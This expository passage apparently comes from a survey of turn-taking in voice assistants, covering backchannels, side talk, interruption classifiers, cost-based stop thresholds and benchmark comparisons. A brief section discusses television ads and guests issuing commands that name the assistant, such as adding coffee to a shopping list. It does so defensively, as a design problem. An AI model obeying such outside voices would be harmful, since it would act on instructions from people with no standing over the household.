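The assistant can pause silently. This suits side talk that continues after the assistant finishes its sentence, especially when the next sentence contains an amount, an address or a warning. Goffman describes a human example from a study of Scottish clinics for children. A mother sits at the doctor's desk while he reads, takes notes and talks to his nurse. She keeps quiet but remains ready to answer, "almost as well behaved", Goffman writes, as the machines that airline ticket clerks use. People easily tolerate silence in a kitchen, where talk comes and goes around the work. On the phone, a caller who turns back after ten seconds of silence may think the line has dropped, so a phone agent that pauses should speak soon after the side talk ends.

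The assistant can lower its voice, as Goffman describes speakers doing out of deference. This suits material that the user doesn't need to hear fully, such as a news summary, but not quantities. If the system has misjudged the speech, lowering its voice does very little harm, because the sentence continues and the volume can go back up.

When the assistant resumes, it can give a short recap, but to do this well it has to know where the user stopped listening. *PACE* (2026), which describes a way of managing what a voice assistant remembers of the conversation, distinguishes the text the assistant has generated from the part that has been played, which the user could have heard. A cascade that loses track of this difference may resume in the wrong place. But even the played words are only an upper limit on what the cook took in, since the last few played while she was talking to Tom. The assistant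 should go back to the start of the sentence she talked over, as Goodwin's speakers did. After a one-second aside, repeating the amount is enough ("that's two hundred grams"). After several minutes, it should also give her the place in the recipe ("We'd just added the milk. Next, ...").

The assistant can instead ask "was that for me?" In Clark's account, the speaker should make clear who is to answer, so a listener may reasonably ask when she hasn't. But asking takes a turn in the conversation, and if the words were for Tom, it interrupts both him and the user. Asking fits when the words would make sense as a request to the assistant, ignoring them would matter, and the user has stopped talking. "Can you set a timer?" meets all three conditions if nobody else has answered. "Tom, shut the door" fails the first because it names Tom.

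### "Hold on"

Side talk is easy to recognise when it includes a name, and tests rely on this. Dong and colleagues told the model that wrote their side talk to make the addressee clear from the words alone, through a name, a family term such as "Grandma" or a direct form of address. But because people often show whom they are talking to with a glance, much real side talk has no such marker. A common example is "hold on".

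If the cook says it to the assistant, she wants the assistant to stop talking. But if she says the same two words to a child who is pulling at her sleeve, she wants the child to wait, very possibly so that she can go on listening, and the assistant should keep talking.

When the assistant can't tell whether the cook is talking to it or to the child, pausing is the safer mistake. A needless pause loses her a few seconds, but wrongly going on means talking over someone who has asked it to stop. It should pause silently, because saying "sure, take your time" would answer words that may have been for the child. What happens next usually shows whom she was talking to. If she goes on talking to the child, the assistant can wait. If nobody speaks for several seconds, she may be waiting for the assistant, and it can find out by quietly asking "shall I go on?"

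### A second person who speaks to the assistant

When Tom calls from the doorway to ask how much banana to use, he becomes a participant rather than a bystander, because he is addressing the assistant. Goffman treats joining a conversation already under way as ordinary. Unless the cook has asked for privacy or the device serves only one person, the assistant should stop and answer him as it would her.

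A voice assistant may have to work out for itself whether a speaker is addressing it. Goffman gives the example of a taxi passenger in the front seat who talks sometimes to his friends in the back and sometimes to the driver, leaving the driver to judge which remarks are for him. An assistant in a room full of people is in the same position. *Duplex-MPE* reports that when the assistant's name was removed from a request, the words could often pass as a request to a person in the room, so its designers added other cues that the assistant was being addressed, sometimes in the turn before.

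Addressing the assistant doesn't give Tom authority over everything it does. He can ask how long the pancakes take, but if he tells it to cancel an order on the cook's account, it should check with her. The assistant has to decide separately whether an utterance is meant for it and whether the speaker is entitled to what he asks for. If it checks only whether it is being addressed, it will carry out any guest's instructions.

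Sometimes a second person has a good claim to influence the answer without speaking to the assistant. *Still Between Us?* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) studies people who cut in while the user is making a request, before the assistant has begun to reply. In its example, the user asks "Should we order the new pasta?" and a companion says "No, let's just get the usual." Current assistants may hear this as one person changing her mind. Under the paper's policy, the assistant should take up corrections, practical obstacles, suggestions that serve the user's aim and helpful additions, and ignore other interruptions. The paper offers this as one workable policy and argues that no policy is best for everyone, because users want different things.

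The assistant can take up the companion's remark without breaching the norm, even though he was talking to his friend, as long as it still answers the user. For example, "Do you want the usual, then, or the new pasta?" leaves the decision with her. Simply ordering the usual would breach the norm, because the assistant would be treating a remark meant for someone else as an instruction.

A remark to someone else can even be a reason for the assistant to stop. In some *Duplex-MPE* conversations, one person asks the assistant a question and another person answers it a moment later. The assistant should then stop talking, although nobody has interrupted it. For example, if the cook asks how much a cup of flour weighs and Tom says "a hundred and twenty grams" before the assistant gets to the figure, the assistant doesn't need to finish its sentence. If Tom's figure is wrong, though, the assistant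 has a reason to go on.

### Commands from the television

Speech from a television can sound just like an instruction to the assistant and even include its name. Clark's idea of layers explains why it usually isn't one. A person telling a joke speaks to real listeners, but the characters in the joke speak to each other in a second layer, on top of the real one. A detective who shouts "Call an ambulance!" in a film is asking another character, not anyone in the living room.

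Advertisements are harder, because an advertiser does speak to the real audience and could name the assistant deliberately. "Add our coffee to the shopping list" would then be meant for the device, so it would satisfy the norm about addressees. But the advertiser has no standing in the household. The assistant needs to recognise that the sound comes from a loudspeaker, or that the voice belongs to nobody it serves, and keep reading the recipe. It shouldn't ask "was that for me?" each time, because the question would itself interrupt the cook. If it can't rule out that the cook spoke, it can finish the step, ask "did you want coffee on the list?", and leave the list unchanged until she answers.

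## Studies of people talking to each other

Schegloff, Goodwin and Goffman based their accounts on close readings of particular conversations. Those readings show what people can do with an overlap, but not how often overlaps happen, how long they last, or whether an "okay" that means "go on" sounds different from one that begins a turn. Other researchers have measured these things in large collections of recordings, and a few have run experiments.

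### How often people overlap

Levinson and Torreira (2015), in *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language*, analysed 348 English phone calls, about 38 hours of talk, from the Switchboard collection. One person was speaking 77% of the time, nobody 19.2%, and both people only 3.8%. There were still nearly 9,900 overlaps, or one every 14 seconds, and about 30% of the changes from one speaker to the other happened with an overlap and no silence.

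The two researchers then examined 200 randomly chosen overlaps. In 73% of them, one person was producing a backchannel or a brief word of agreement. About 37% began just after a point where the turn could have ended, and 29% followed a silence, when both people started at nearly the same moment. In about a fifth, someone abandoned an utterance. An overlap could fit more than one category, and 95% fit at least one of the six they counted, so the turn-taking rules of Sacks and his colleagues account for most overlap in these calls.

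The share of overlaps in which a listener murmurs over a speaker is closer to half than to 73%. The 73% also counts cases in which the main speaker started up again while the listener was still finishing a "yeah", and these made up half of the overlaps at a change of speaker. The recordings are also a poor guide to side talk, because two people on the phone have far fewer occasions for it than people in a kitchen. Of the ten overlaps that fitted none of the six categories, one came from a speaker talking to someone else in the room.

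### How quickly a speaker falls silent

When two people talk at once and the second speaker keeps the turn, the length of the overlap is how long the first speaker took to stop. In the Switchboard calls, the median was 205 milliseconds, and three quarters of these overlaps lasted less than 374 milliseconds.

Most of these speakers can't have been reacting to an interruption. Levinson and Torreira put the fastest spoken reaction at about 200 milliseconds for a single prepared vowel, and at 350 when the person must choose between two prepared responses. Many of the first speakers were finishing as the next one came in a little early, or were listeners at the end of an "uh-huh". Somebody left an utterance incomplete in only 21 of the 100 sampled overlaps of this kind, and the published figures don't give a separate time for those.

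The overlaps in which the original speaker kept the floor were somewhat longer, with a median of 389 milliseconds and three quarters under 532. The paper gives the same numbers for how far into the other person's speech these overlaps began, so one set is probably a copying error. It also says these overlaps usually last less than two syllables, which suggests that the lengths are right. In a Dutch collection, the median overlap at a change of speaker was longer, at 470 milliseconds.

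A person who gives way to an interruption therefore probably does so within about half a second, though this is inferred from the length of all overlaps. The *τ-Voice* test allows an agent two seconds, roughly four times as long. Some human overlaps last longer because both people want to speak, and they slow down, get louder or repeat syllables until one gives up. Syllable repetition appeared in 8% of the sample.

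### The silence between turns

Across ten languages, the most frequent gap between a yes-or-no question and its answer is between 0 and 200 milliseconds. The researchers counted a nod or an audible breath as the start of an answer, so the gaps are shorter than they would be if only words counted.

Preparing even one word takes a speaker 600 milliseconds or more, so people must plan their answers while the other person is still talking. Heldner and Edlund (2010) doubted that the timing is as precise as this implies. In their recordings, about 40% of speaker changes involved an overlap, and between 41% and 45% had gaps longer than 200 milliseconds, possibly long enough to react to the silence itself. Levinson and Torreira reply that a listener needs about 200 milliseconds to tell a silence from the closed part of a consonant such as "t", and at least 200 more to start speaking. Adding the time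 needed to choose a response brings the total to about 550 milliseconds for a person who waits for silence, and most replies come sooner. Levinson and Torreira accept that listeners react to cues just before the silence, such as the pitch of the last syllable.

These timings also affect how listeners interpret a needless pause. After a request, a gap of 700 milliseconds or more tends to come before an unwelcome answer, and in experiments people begin to expect trouble at about 600 milliseconds. In one recorded call, a man asks whether someone will be in the office on Monday, hears two seconds of silence and answers himself, "Probably not." The two freight-negotiating cascades that Popoca Moran and colleagues tested typically stayed quiet for longer than that after a false stop. A carrier who had just asked for more money could easily take that silence as a refusal.

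### What distinguishes a backchannel from the start of a turn

The best evidence on acoustic cues comes from pairs of people playing computer games. *Affirmative Cue Words in Task-Oriented Dialogue* (Gravano, Hirschberg and Beňuš, 2012) uses about nine hours of recordings of 13 Americans guiding each other in matching and placing images. A curtain separated the players, so they could communicate only by voice. Words such as "okay", "yeah" and "mm-hm" made up 7.8% of everything they said. Three people sorted all 5,456 of these words by function, such as agreeing, starting a new topic or merely showing attention.

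The word itself is the most useful clue to whether it is a backchannel. "Mm-hm" was a backchannel 395 times out of 478, and "uh-huh" 148 times out of 169. "Yeah" was a backchannel only 69 times out of 903, and "okay" 120 times out of 2,265. "Okay" was much more often an agreement (1,092 times) or the opening of a new topic (543 times).

Position also helps identify backchannels. The same person said nothing more after nearly all of them, whereas an "okay" that opened a topic was followed by the topic. But a system that has to decide quickly can't wait to hear whether the person keeps talking.

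Pitch and loudness separate some uses of a word. More than 60% of the backchannels "mm-hm", "uh-huh", "okay" and "yeah" ended with rising pitch, while "okay" and "yeah" as agreements mostly ended with falling or level pitch. An "okay" that opened a new topic was louder than the others. But pitch and loudness hardly help with "mm-hm" and "uh-huh", which also usually rose when they expressed agreement and were no louder or softer than the backchannels.

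Duration is a less dependable cue. *Dialogue Act Modeling for Automatic Tagging and Recognition of Conversational Speech* (2000), a study of Switchboard calls, found that agreements were consistently longer and louder than backchannels that used the same words. But when Gravano, Benus and colleagues played people an "okay" by itself, in *On the role of context and prosody in the interpretation of 'okay'* (2007), the listeners were slightly more likely to call a longer one a backchannel. They also heard softer tokens as backchannels, which agrees with the Switchboard study. The strongest cue in the test was a rise in pitch at the end of the word, which had a correlation of 0.75 with the share of backchannel votes.

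### Sound, text and both

In the same listening test, people could tell little from the sound alone. Twenty listeners heard 54 examples of "okay" and labelled each as agreement, backchannel or new topic. On a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement, their choices scored 0.12 when they heard only the word. The score rose to 0.29 when they also heard the turn it came from and the turn before, close to the 0.31 that the three original labellers reached with the whole conversation available.

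The context helped mainly with new topics, where agreement rose from 0.16 to 0.50. For backchannels it rose only from 0.12 to 0.16. Listeners outside a conversation often can't tell whether an "okay" means "I agree" or "I'm listening", and the speaker may not have had just one of these in mind.

Trained classifiers do best with sound and text together, and much worse with sound alone. The table gives the share of words they misclassified.

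| Information available | "Okay", "yeah" and similar words in the games | Agreements and backchannels in Switchboard calls |
|---|---|---|
| Sound alone | 41.3% | 27.1% |
| Text alone | 16.8% | 19.0% |
| Sound and text | 14.3% | 15.3% |

The columns come from different tasks, so comparisons are mainly useful within a column. For the games, a simple rule that used only the word had an error rate of 27.7%, compared with about 9% to 11% for people. With acoustic measurements alone, none of the three learning methods that Gravano and colleagues tried beat the simple rule. The text figures also depend on an accurate transcript, typed by hand. With only the information available while someone is still speaking, the error rate rose to 17.4% for sound and text and 21.4% for text alone.

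The result most relevant to an assistant deciding whether to go on talking is less encouraging. The researchers limited the classifier to what a live system would have heard and tested it on picking out backchannels from words that stood alone at the start of a turn. Its error rate was 11.51%, compared with 11.56% for a rule that counted only "mm-hm" and "uh-huh" as backchannels, and always counted them. Both rates are low because most of these words are not backchannels. The rule misses all 214 backchannels that used another word, which is 28% of the total in the recordings, so an assistant that followed it would stop for every "okay" and "yeah".

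Nearly all the classifier's mistakes were confusions between agreement and backchannel, the distinction that also divided the human labellers. Shriberg, Bates and colleagues (1998) had the same difficulty with Switchboard in *Can Prosody Aid the Automatic Classification of Dialog Acts in Conversational Speech?*. The confusion matters mainly when the user has just heard a question or a price, as in the removal firm's offer. These classifiers date from 2012 and earlier, so their error rates can't be used to judge the limits of current systems. But people's pronunciations of the two kinds of "mm-hm" overlap, so even a better classifier would have to use the context to tell them apart.

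### Distracted listeners and worse stories

*Listeners as Co-Narrators* (Bavelas, Coates and Johnson, 2000) tested whether speakers ignore listener feedback. If they did, an assistant that talked on without noticing feedback would be behaving much as people do. The researchers sat pairs of strangers face to face and asked one to tell the other about a close call, such as a near-accident while skiing.

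They distinguished two kinds of feedback, much as Goodwin separated "uh huh" from "oh wow". Generic responses, such as a nod or "mhm", would suit almost any story. Specific responses, such as a wince, a look of fear or a phrase that completes the narrator's sentence, fit only what the narrator is saying at that moment.

In the first experiment, with 39 pairs, some listeners had to work out how many days remained until Christmas while the other person spoke. In the first minute of the story, attentive listeners gave about 13 generic responses and nearly 4 specific ones, or one response every 3.5 seconds, while distracted listeners gave about 6 generic responses and almost no specific ones. Raters who couldn't see the listener rated how well each narrator told the story from 1 to 5. The average was 3.10 with an attentive listener and 2.15 with a distracted one, although the plots were equally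 promising.

In this design, the narrators had heard the instructions, so they may not have bothered to tell a good story to someone who was counting days. In the second experiment, with 24 pairs, narrators didn't know what their listeners were doing. Half the listeners followed the story, and half pressed a hidden button at every word that began with "t". The button-pressers looked at the narrator and listened closely, but to the words rather than the story. Their specific responses fell from 2.2 a minute to fewer than one every ten minutes, while their generic ones stayed at about 80% of the normal rate.

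The stories suffered most at the end. Judges counted faults such as finishing abruptly, rambling, choppy delivery or insisting that the danger was real. Out of a possible three faults, endings told to attentive listeners averaged 0.4 and endings told to button-pressers averaged 2.25. One skilled narrator, a logger, described the tip of a falling tree clipping his foot and got a slight nod. He then said "I don't know how exciting that is", explained again that there had been no escape route, and trailed off with "So... that's all!"

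The experiments show that people tell stories less well when the listener is distracted. Bavelas and her colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't prove missing feedback was the cause. A dull story also draws fewer responses, so narrator and listener affect each other, and the usual statistical method for testing whether a cause works through an intermediate step can't account for this.

Many of the responses were also visible, so a voice assistant without a camera would miss them. Bavelas and her colleagues review earlier experiments that come closer to its situation. People giving instructions over an intercom used more words when the listener's feedback was reduced or missing, and speakers in a similar task did the same when it arrived late. In another experiment, listeners understood a film summary better when they could give feedback.

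The button-pressers said "mhm" at the right moments without following the story. Bavelas and her colleagues caution against treating generic responses as a sign of inattention, since they are the most common kind from attentive listeners too. But a well-timed "mhm" doesn't show that the user has taken in the dose or address an assistant has just read out.

### Differences between languages and speakers

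*Universals and cultural variation in turn taking in conversation* (2009) compared ten languages and is the source of the figure of 0 to 200 milliseconds. People avoided overlap and kept silences short in all ten, but the average gap before an answer ranged from 7 milliseconds in Japanese to 236 in English and nearly 470 in Danish. According to *Human turn-taking development* (2025), a more recent comparison of 24 languages found an average gap between turns of 59 milliseconds.

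Some communities respond more slowly than any of the ten. *Expanded transition spaces* examines conversations in Garrwa, an Australian language, in which about half of the silences lasted longer than 0.9 seconds. Answers to questions came after 0.75 seconds on average. The comparison is rough because the sample had only 62 questions and answers and the methods differed. Still, a one-second silence may be normal in Garrwa conversation, while on an American phone call it suggests a problem.

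Tolerance for simultaneous speech also varies. *Turn-Taking and Vocal Coordination in Mother–Child Mixed-Hearing Dyads* (2026) cites ethnographic reports that Italian speakers accept more of it than English speakers. These reports are observers' impressions, and measured rates of overlap would be firmer evidence.

Japanese is the usual example of a language with a lot of listener feedback. Linguists describe Japanese listeners as responding considerably more often than English speakers, frequently in the middle of the speaker's sentence. The Japanese word for these responses is *aizuchi*. An assistant that stopped at every voice would be annoying in English and close to unusable in Japanese. An assistant that mistook frequent responses for impatience would misjudge an attentive Japanese listener, and one that expected them might wrongly conclude that a quieter user had stopped listening.

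Speakers of the same language also differ. In the American games, one player produced 65 of the 148 "uh-huh" backchannels. A fixed list of words or a fixed length of sound or silence will therefore suit some users better than others, even in one country. An assistant could start from the norms of the user's language and adjust based on how often she responds and what she does afterwards.

### From human speakers to machines

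Developers already judge machines against human conversation. *Full-Duplex-Bench* (Lin, Lian and colleagues, 2025) evaluates the timing of a model's own backchannels by comparing it with 118 native speakers, who listened to 28 minutes of American English and said "hmm" or "yes" wherever it seemed fitting. This measures how closely the model resembles a person, and people may not want an assistant to behave like one.

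Some of the human pattern may carry over to conversations with machines. Gravano and colleagues cite experiments in which people reacted to turn-taking signals in a synthetic voice as they did to those in a human one. But in 2012 the same researchers observed that users of spoken dialogue systems hardly ever gave backchannels. They suggested this was because users found the systems unnatural and the systems couldn't recognise backchannels anyway. If so, recordings of people using a poor assistant would understate how much feedback they would give a good one.

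Recordings of human conversation also reflect manners that may not apply to a voice assistant. People let a friend finish a sentence partly because interrupting is rude, and a friend who is interrupted may try to keep talking. A cook doesn't need to be polite to a recipe assistant and may want it to stop at the first syllable of "wait", sooner than any person would.

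## How systems decide whether to stop: detectors of interruption and acknowledgement

An assistant that stops at the first sound of "wait" has to decide while the listener could still be saying "well, yeah". Every method in use trades speed against certainty, and the methods differ mainly in what the system waits for before it stops talking.

### Stopping at any speech

The simplest method uses voice activity detection (VAD), which judges from moment to moment whether incoming sound contains speech. The detector in *FireRedChat* (2025), a voice system from the Chinese company Xiaohongshu, gives each 10-millisecond slice of sound a probability of containing speech. If it finds speech while the assistant is talking, the system stops.

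Stopping at any voice is fast and still common. NVIDIA says that its speech recogniser, which processes sound in chunks of 80 milliseconds, detects a new voice within 80 to 160 milliseconds. The system in *TASTE2* (2026) stops as soon as it detects a voice, before it has recognised a word. Even if the voice is only saying "mm-hm", the system closes the connection to its speech generator, deletes the audio that the user hasn't heard yet, resets the interruption signal and opens a new connection for the next reply.

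Developers can make the detector more cautious. *FireRedChat* compares three systems by how long each needs to catch 90% of the moments when a user starts speaking, and by how often each stops for noise or another person's voice while the user is silent. The fastest took 90 milliseconds and had a false-stop rate of 78.1%. The second took 140 milliseconds, with a rate of 33.4%. FireRedChat's own detector, which learns the user's voice, took 170 milliseconds, with a rate of 10.2%. That improvement is worth the extra 80 milliseconds. But the test treats any speech by the user as a reason to stop, so a system that stopped at every "mm-hm" could get a perfect score.

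### Waiting for length or for words

A simple way to avoid stopping for backchannels is to ignore short sounds. One of the cascades in the freight negotiations used LiveKit's toolkit for building voice agents. By default, the toolkit counts speech as an interruption only after it has lasted 0.5 seconds, according to LiveKit's *Turn handling options*.

The half-second minimum delays every correct stop. If the cook says "wait", a system that stops at any speech could fall silent after 0.1 or 0.2 seconds. With the minimum, it has to wait at least 0.5 seconds, however clear the word was, plus any network or playback delay. The assistant says at least one more word in that time. People probably give way within about half a second in total, so the minimum alone takes as long as a human speaker would.

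The wait can still save time overall. For example, suppose three of ten overlaps are interruptions and seven are backchannels, and each false stop causes two seconds of silence. The minimum adds a total of 1.5 seconds of delay to the three interruptions, so preventing a single false stop would more than make up for it. However, the delay comes when the user most wants control, and the total time saved doesn't reflect this.

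An utterance's length is also a poor guide to its meaning. Under a half-second minimum, a curt "stop" can be too short to count as an interruption, while a slow "yeah, yeah" is long enough. The LiveKit agent that Popoca Moran and colleagues tested had this minimum and still stopped at nearly every backchannel.

A second rule, which counts words, is an option in Pipecat, the toolkit behind the other freight cascade. According to Pipecat's *User turn strategies*, the developer sets a minimum number of recognised words, which applies only while the agent is speaking. If the minimum is two, neither "okay" nor "stop" alone will interrupt the agent. Two words take about 0.8 seconds to say at an ordinary pace, and the recogniser then needs time to transcribe them, so the agent takes close to a second to stop for a real interruption.

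Pipecat also discards speech below the minimum, so it never reaches the language model. This keeps a stray "okay" from being treated as an answer. But if a user says "no" to a wrong address, the agent keeps talking and has no record of the objection.

### Classifiers that listen for an interruption

A fixed wait treats "stop!" and "mm-hm" alike. A classifier can stop quickly for a clear case and take longer over a doubtful one.

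LiveKit's *Solving unwanted interruptions with Adaptive Interruption Handling* describes a classifier that uses only audio. Once voice activity detection (VAD) finds speech, the classifier examines the waveform's shape, how sharply the speech begins, how long it lasts, and its pitch and rhythm. LiveKit trained it on hundreds of hours of people talking to each other. Recordings of people talking to voice agents contain few backchannels, because most agents can't handle them.

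According to LiveKit's *Adaptive interruption handling*, the classifier can mistake a user's speech for a backchannel when she corrects the assistant just after it starts speaking or briefly answers its last question. For the first second of each turn, the system therefore goes back to stopping at any speech. At the end of the turn, it keeps late-arriving words as a possible answer if the user spoke them during the last few seconds. LiveKit's documentation gives this window as 3.5 seconds in one place and 1 second in another. The window is a crude version of the turn-taking rule that an "ok" after a question is an answer, because it applies whether the assistant's turn ends in a question or a remark.

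Other classifiers use the words themselves. In the forum thread *Roadmap for adaptive interruption handling in self-hosted LiveKit workers?*, developers who run their own servers are advised to leave VAD on and put a classifier between it and the stop. The classifier checks each partial transcript as it arrives, so it can ignore "yeah" but stop the assistant at "yeah, but". This approach depends on the speech recogniser, though, and *F-Actor* (2026) reports that very short responses sometimes get no transcript or no time stamp.

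Xia, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic-Aware Interruption Detection in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, combine sound and meaning by connecting an audio encoder to a small language model with about 0.6 billion parameters. They train it first to transcribe speech, so that it learns to connect sounds with words, and then to answer yes or no to whether the user has interrupted. For the second stage, they take recordings in which the start of the interruption is known, cut them off at random points, and label each clip "yes" if it ends after the interruption begins and "no" if it ends before. They also move this boundary one word later, so that the model gets a little more speech before it should answer "yes". In use, the model repeatedly processes all the user's speech so far, and the system stops only after three "yes" answers in a row. The later boundary and the three-answer rule both reduce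 false stops but delay true ones.

### How sure the system has to be

A classifier of this kind outputs the probability p that the speech is an interruption, and someone must choose the threshold p has to reach before the assistant stops. Let C_false be the loss from stopping when the speech is not an interruption, and C_miss the loss from talking over a real one. Assume that a correct decision has zero loss.

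If the assistant stops, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_false. If it talks on, the expected cost is p × C_miss. Stopping is cheaper when

p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false,

and rearranging gives the rule: stop when

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

Only the ratio of the two costs matters. If they are equal, the threshold is 0.5.

With the recipe reader, a false stop means that a cook with dough on her hands must ask the assistant to go on, while a missed interruption means that she must say "wait" again. If we score the false stop 4 and the missed interruption 1, numbers made up for illustration, the threshold is 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8.

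Suppose a medical hotline's assistant is reading out a child's painkiller dose when the caller breaks in with "but he's already had some". Talking over her could lead to an overdose, while a false stop makes the call a little longer, so we weight a miss at 19 and a false stop at 1. The threshold is then 1 / (1 + 19) = 0.05.

Suppose both assistants hear a sound with p = 0.3. For the recipe reader, the expected loss is 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 from stopping and 0.3 from continuing, so it should keep talking. For the hotline, the expected loss is 0.7 from stopping and 0.3 × 19 = 5.7 from continuing, so it should stop. The same is true for any sound with p between 0.05 and 0.8, so a shared threshold gives the wrong decision for one of the two assistants whenever p is in that range.

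The simpler designs fit the same formula. An assistant that stops at any speech in effect has a threshold of 0, which is right only if false stops do no harm. A half-duplex assistant that can't be interrupted has a threshold of 1, as though missed interruptions did no harm.

Some products let developers set the score above which a sound counts as an interruption. Pipecat can use a classifier from the audio company Krisp, with a default threshold of 0.5, which is right if missing an interruption and stopping falsely are equally bad. The phone company Telnyx lets customers set a threshold for each voice assistant they build and suggests starting at 0.4, which implies that a miss is one and a half times as bad as a false stop. This interpretation holds only if the classifier's scores are accurate probabilities, so that about 40% of the sounds that score 0.4 really are interruptions. A developer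 can check this only with recordings of her own users.

Even a separate threshold for each assistant is coarse, because the harm from a wrong decision and the probability that the listener wants the turn both change from sentence to sentence. The hotline should stop readily during general advice but less readily while it reads out an emergency number, because a false stop may leave the caller with half of it. A listener who says "ok" is much more likely to want the turn after a question than in the middle of a list.

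The system's third choice is to wait for more evidence. Suppose the cook says "yeah" and p is 0.3. A quarter of a second later, p will have dropped if she has gone quiet, or be close to 1 if she has continued with "but". Waiting is worthwhile if the extra evidence is likely to change the decision and the delay does little harm. The recipe reader can usually wait, but the hotline would already have stopped.

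### Stopping first and resuming later

A system can also stop at once and check afterwards whether it was right. This keeps true stops fast and makes false ones less disruptive, which lowers the threshold for stopping. If the recipe reader could recover from a false stop so smoothly that the penalty was only 0.25, the threshold would fall from 0.8 to 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.2.

LiveKit's toolkit has such a recovery. If the agent stops, the user stays silent and the recogniser finds no words for two seconds, the agent continues from where it left off. It therefore resumes after a cough or a dropped spoon, which produce no transcript, but a clearly spoken backchannel such as "yeah" is transcribed and goes to the language model as the user's turn. The recovery mostly repairs false stops caused by noise, and helps with an "mm-hm" only when the recogniser misses it.

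After an empty interruption, Pipecat has the language model either ask the user to repeat or continue from where it left off. By default, it does this only once in a row. The recovery starts when an idle turn times out, normally five seconds after the user stops speaking.

A wait of two or five seconds is long in a conversation, since callers begin to expect trouble after about 0.6 seconds of silence. With a shorter wait, though, the assistant may start talking again while a user who said "wait..." is still thinking. A classifier that judged the sound during the pause could let the assistant resume after a few tenths of a second. The system would have to keep its unplayed audio, which *TASTE2* deletes in the second step of its clean-up.

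### Models that decide several times a second

In all these designs, a separate component decides when the assistant stops. Lu and colleagues sort systems by whether that decision takes place in an outside module, in a small predictor that reads the language model's internal state, or in the stream of units (tokens) from which the model builds its speech. A fourth possibility, in which a model would represent both voices in one shared form, exists only as a proposal.

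Moshi, a speech model from 2024, is the best-known early example of the third kind. Every 80 milliseconds, it combines the user's latest sound with its own and predicts its next bit of speech. A parallel stream of text, which its developers call an "inner monologue", helps it keep to the point. Moshi falls silent when it predicts that silence should come next, without any component signalling it to stop.

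*DuplexSLA* (2026) gives an example of how such a model handles an overlap. While the assistant is saying that physical health is the most important thing, the user says "you are right", and the assistant keeps talking. The user then adds "but the project schedule is tight". The assistant says one more word as the user begins this, then goes silent. The model also marks the event as an interruption in an output channel for labels. If the user had said nothing after "you are right", the label would have been "backchannel" and the assistant would have kept talking. The model can change its decision at every step, so it doesn't need to classify "you are right" as soon as it hears it.

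In May 2026 the company Thinking Machines announced a much larger model of this type, TML-Interaction-Small (SiliconANGLE, 2026). According to Thinking Machines' *Interaction Models*, it processes a conversation in steps of 200 milliseconds, taking in a slice of sound, video or text and producing a slice of output. The model receives silence and overlap as part of its input, so it has no separate component for managing turns. A second model handles longer reasoning in the background while the first goes on talking and listening. The model has 276 billion parameters but uses only 12 billion at a time, because each step has to finish before the next slice of sound arrives. When it was announced, the company's larger models were too slow for this.

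GPT-Live, which OpenAI released two months later, also manages turns inside the voice model. *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* (Uberti and Malkani, 2026) explains that OpenAI's earlier voice systems used a small model called a turn detector to judge when the user had finished, and the large model could begin work only after that. Guessing too early cut the user off, and guessing too late made the reply feel slow. In GPT-Live, sound flows into and out of the voice model continuously, with no detector in between.

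Part of the old problem remains because ChatGPT still shows the conversation as separate messages, and a server has to divide overlapping speech into turns. The server keeps the newest message provisional until one speaker has been talking for long enough. When the user speaks in the middle of a reply, it prioritises keeping the displayed reply coherent. These decisions also trade speed against certainty, but the server makes them separately from the live audio, so a slow decision doesn't delay the voice.

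A full-duplex model still has to trade off false stops against missed interruptions, but it has far more information than a VAD, including what it was saying and what the user said before. Its training sets the balance between the two errors, and Popoca Moran and colleagues found no interruption settings in GPT-Live. Lu and colleagues report that Moshi's training data included Fisher, a collection of recorded phone calls, so some of what it learned about overlapping speech comes from strangers talking on the phone, which may not suit an assistant that reads out recipes or answers a hotline.

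Developers disagree about whether the main model should make these decisions. Thinking Machines argues that components such as VAD are much less intelligent than the model they control and so hold it back, whereas a decision made inside the model improves as the model does. *JoyAI-Talker* argues that constant small timing decisions use up the main model's capacity and weaken its reasoning. It gives the task to a separate layer around the model and accepts a slightly slower response. The main question is how much understanding the decision requires. Responding to "stop" requires very little, but to interpret an "ok" after a price, the layer would have to know what the assistant had just said.

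### Testing the detector by itself

Xia and colleagues built the most detailed test of this kind, with 3,700 clips from about ten hours of audio. Most of the clips are real conversations in English or Chinese. Each language has 500 clips with only backchannels or fillers, 500 in which an interruption begins immediately, and 600 in which a backchannel turns into an interruption. The other 500 clips contain noise or near-silence.

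The researchers measured how often each system made false stops and how long it took to stop after a real interruption began. They also calculated an average penalty in seconds. For a correct stop, the penalty is the delay; for a missed interruption, it is the length of the unwanted speech that follows; and for a false stop, it is the length of the whole turn.

| System | Delay, English | False stops, English | False stops, Chinese | False stops, noise and near-silence | Average penalty |
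|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain VAD (FSMN-VAD) | 0 s | 90.6% | 91.5% | 39.2% | 3.63 s |
| Silero VAD, in the Freeze-Omni system | 0.14 s | 66.9% | 51.3% | 15.4% | 2.13 s |
| FireRedChat's detector | 0.47 s | 73.4% | 33.8% | 9.8% | 2.63 s |
| Moshi | 2.52 s | 1.0% | not tested | 46.4% | 3.19 s |
| Xia and colleagues' classifier | 0.44 s | 14.0% | 13.8% | 2.6% | 0.71 s |

Plain VAD (first row) stops for nearly everything, while Moshi (fourth row) hardly ever stops for English backchannels but takes two and a half seconds to yield. The classifier avoids most false stops and is still about as quick as a person. FireRedChat's detector had a false-stop rate of 73.4% on the English clips here, compared with 10.2% in its makers' test, because this test includes the user's own backchannels.

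The classifier's lead is smaller than it looks, for several reasons. The percentages are shares of all clips, including those that open with a real interruption. If all the classifier's false stops in English came from the 1,100 clips that contain a backchannel, it failed on about one in five of these. Its training data also went through much the same labelling process as the test, which gave it an advantage over the others. The labels came from language models that read the transcripts to find the word where an acknowledgement turned into something more. Earlier text-only classifiers misjudged about 17% of short responses in the computer-game recordings and 19% in the Switchboard calls.

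The test counted a false stop by the plain detector on 90.6% of the English clips. Only 69% of those clips contain a backchannel, so the test must have counted many stops at real interruptions as false. This may happen when a detector fires a moment before the labelled first sound.

The comparison is also unfair to Moshi. For the VAD systems, the researchers used the moment of detection, as if the voice stopped instantly, so the plain detector gets a delay of zero. For Moshi, they measured when its speech actually ended. This method would also count a reply that ended naturally as a stop, which may explain some of Moshi's "false stops" in near-silence.

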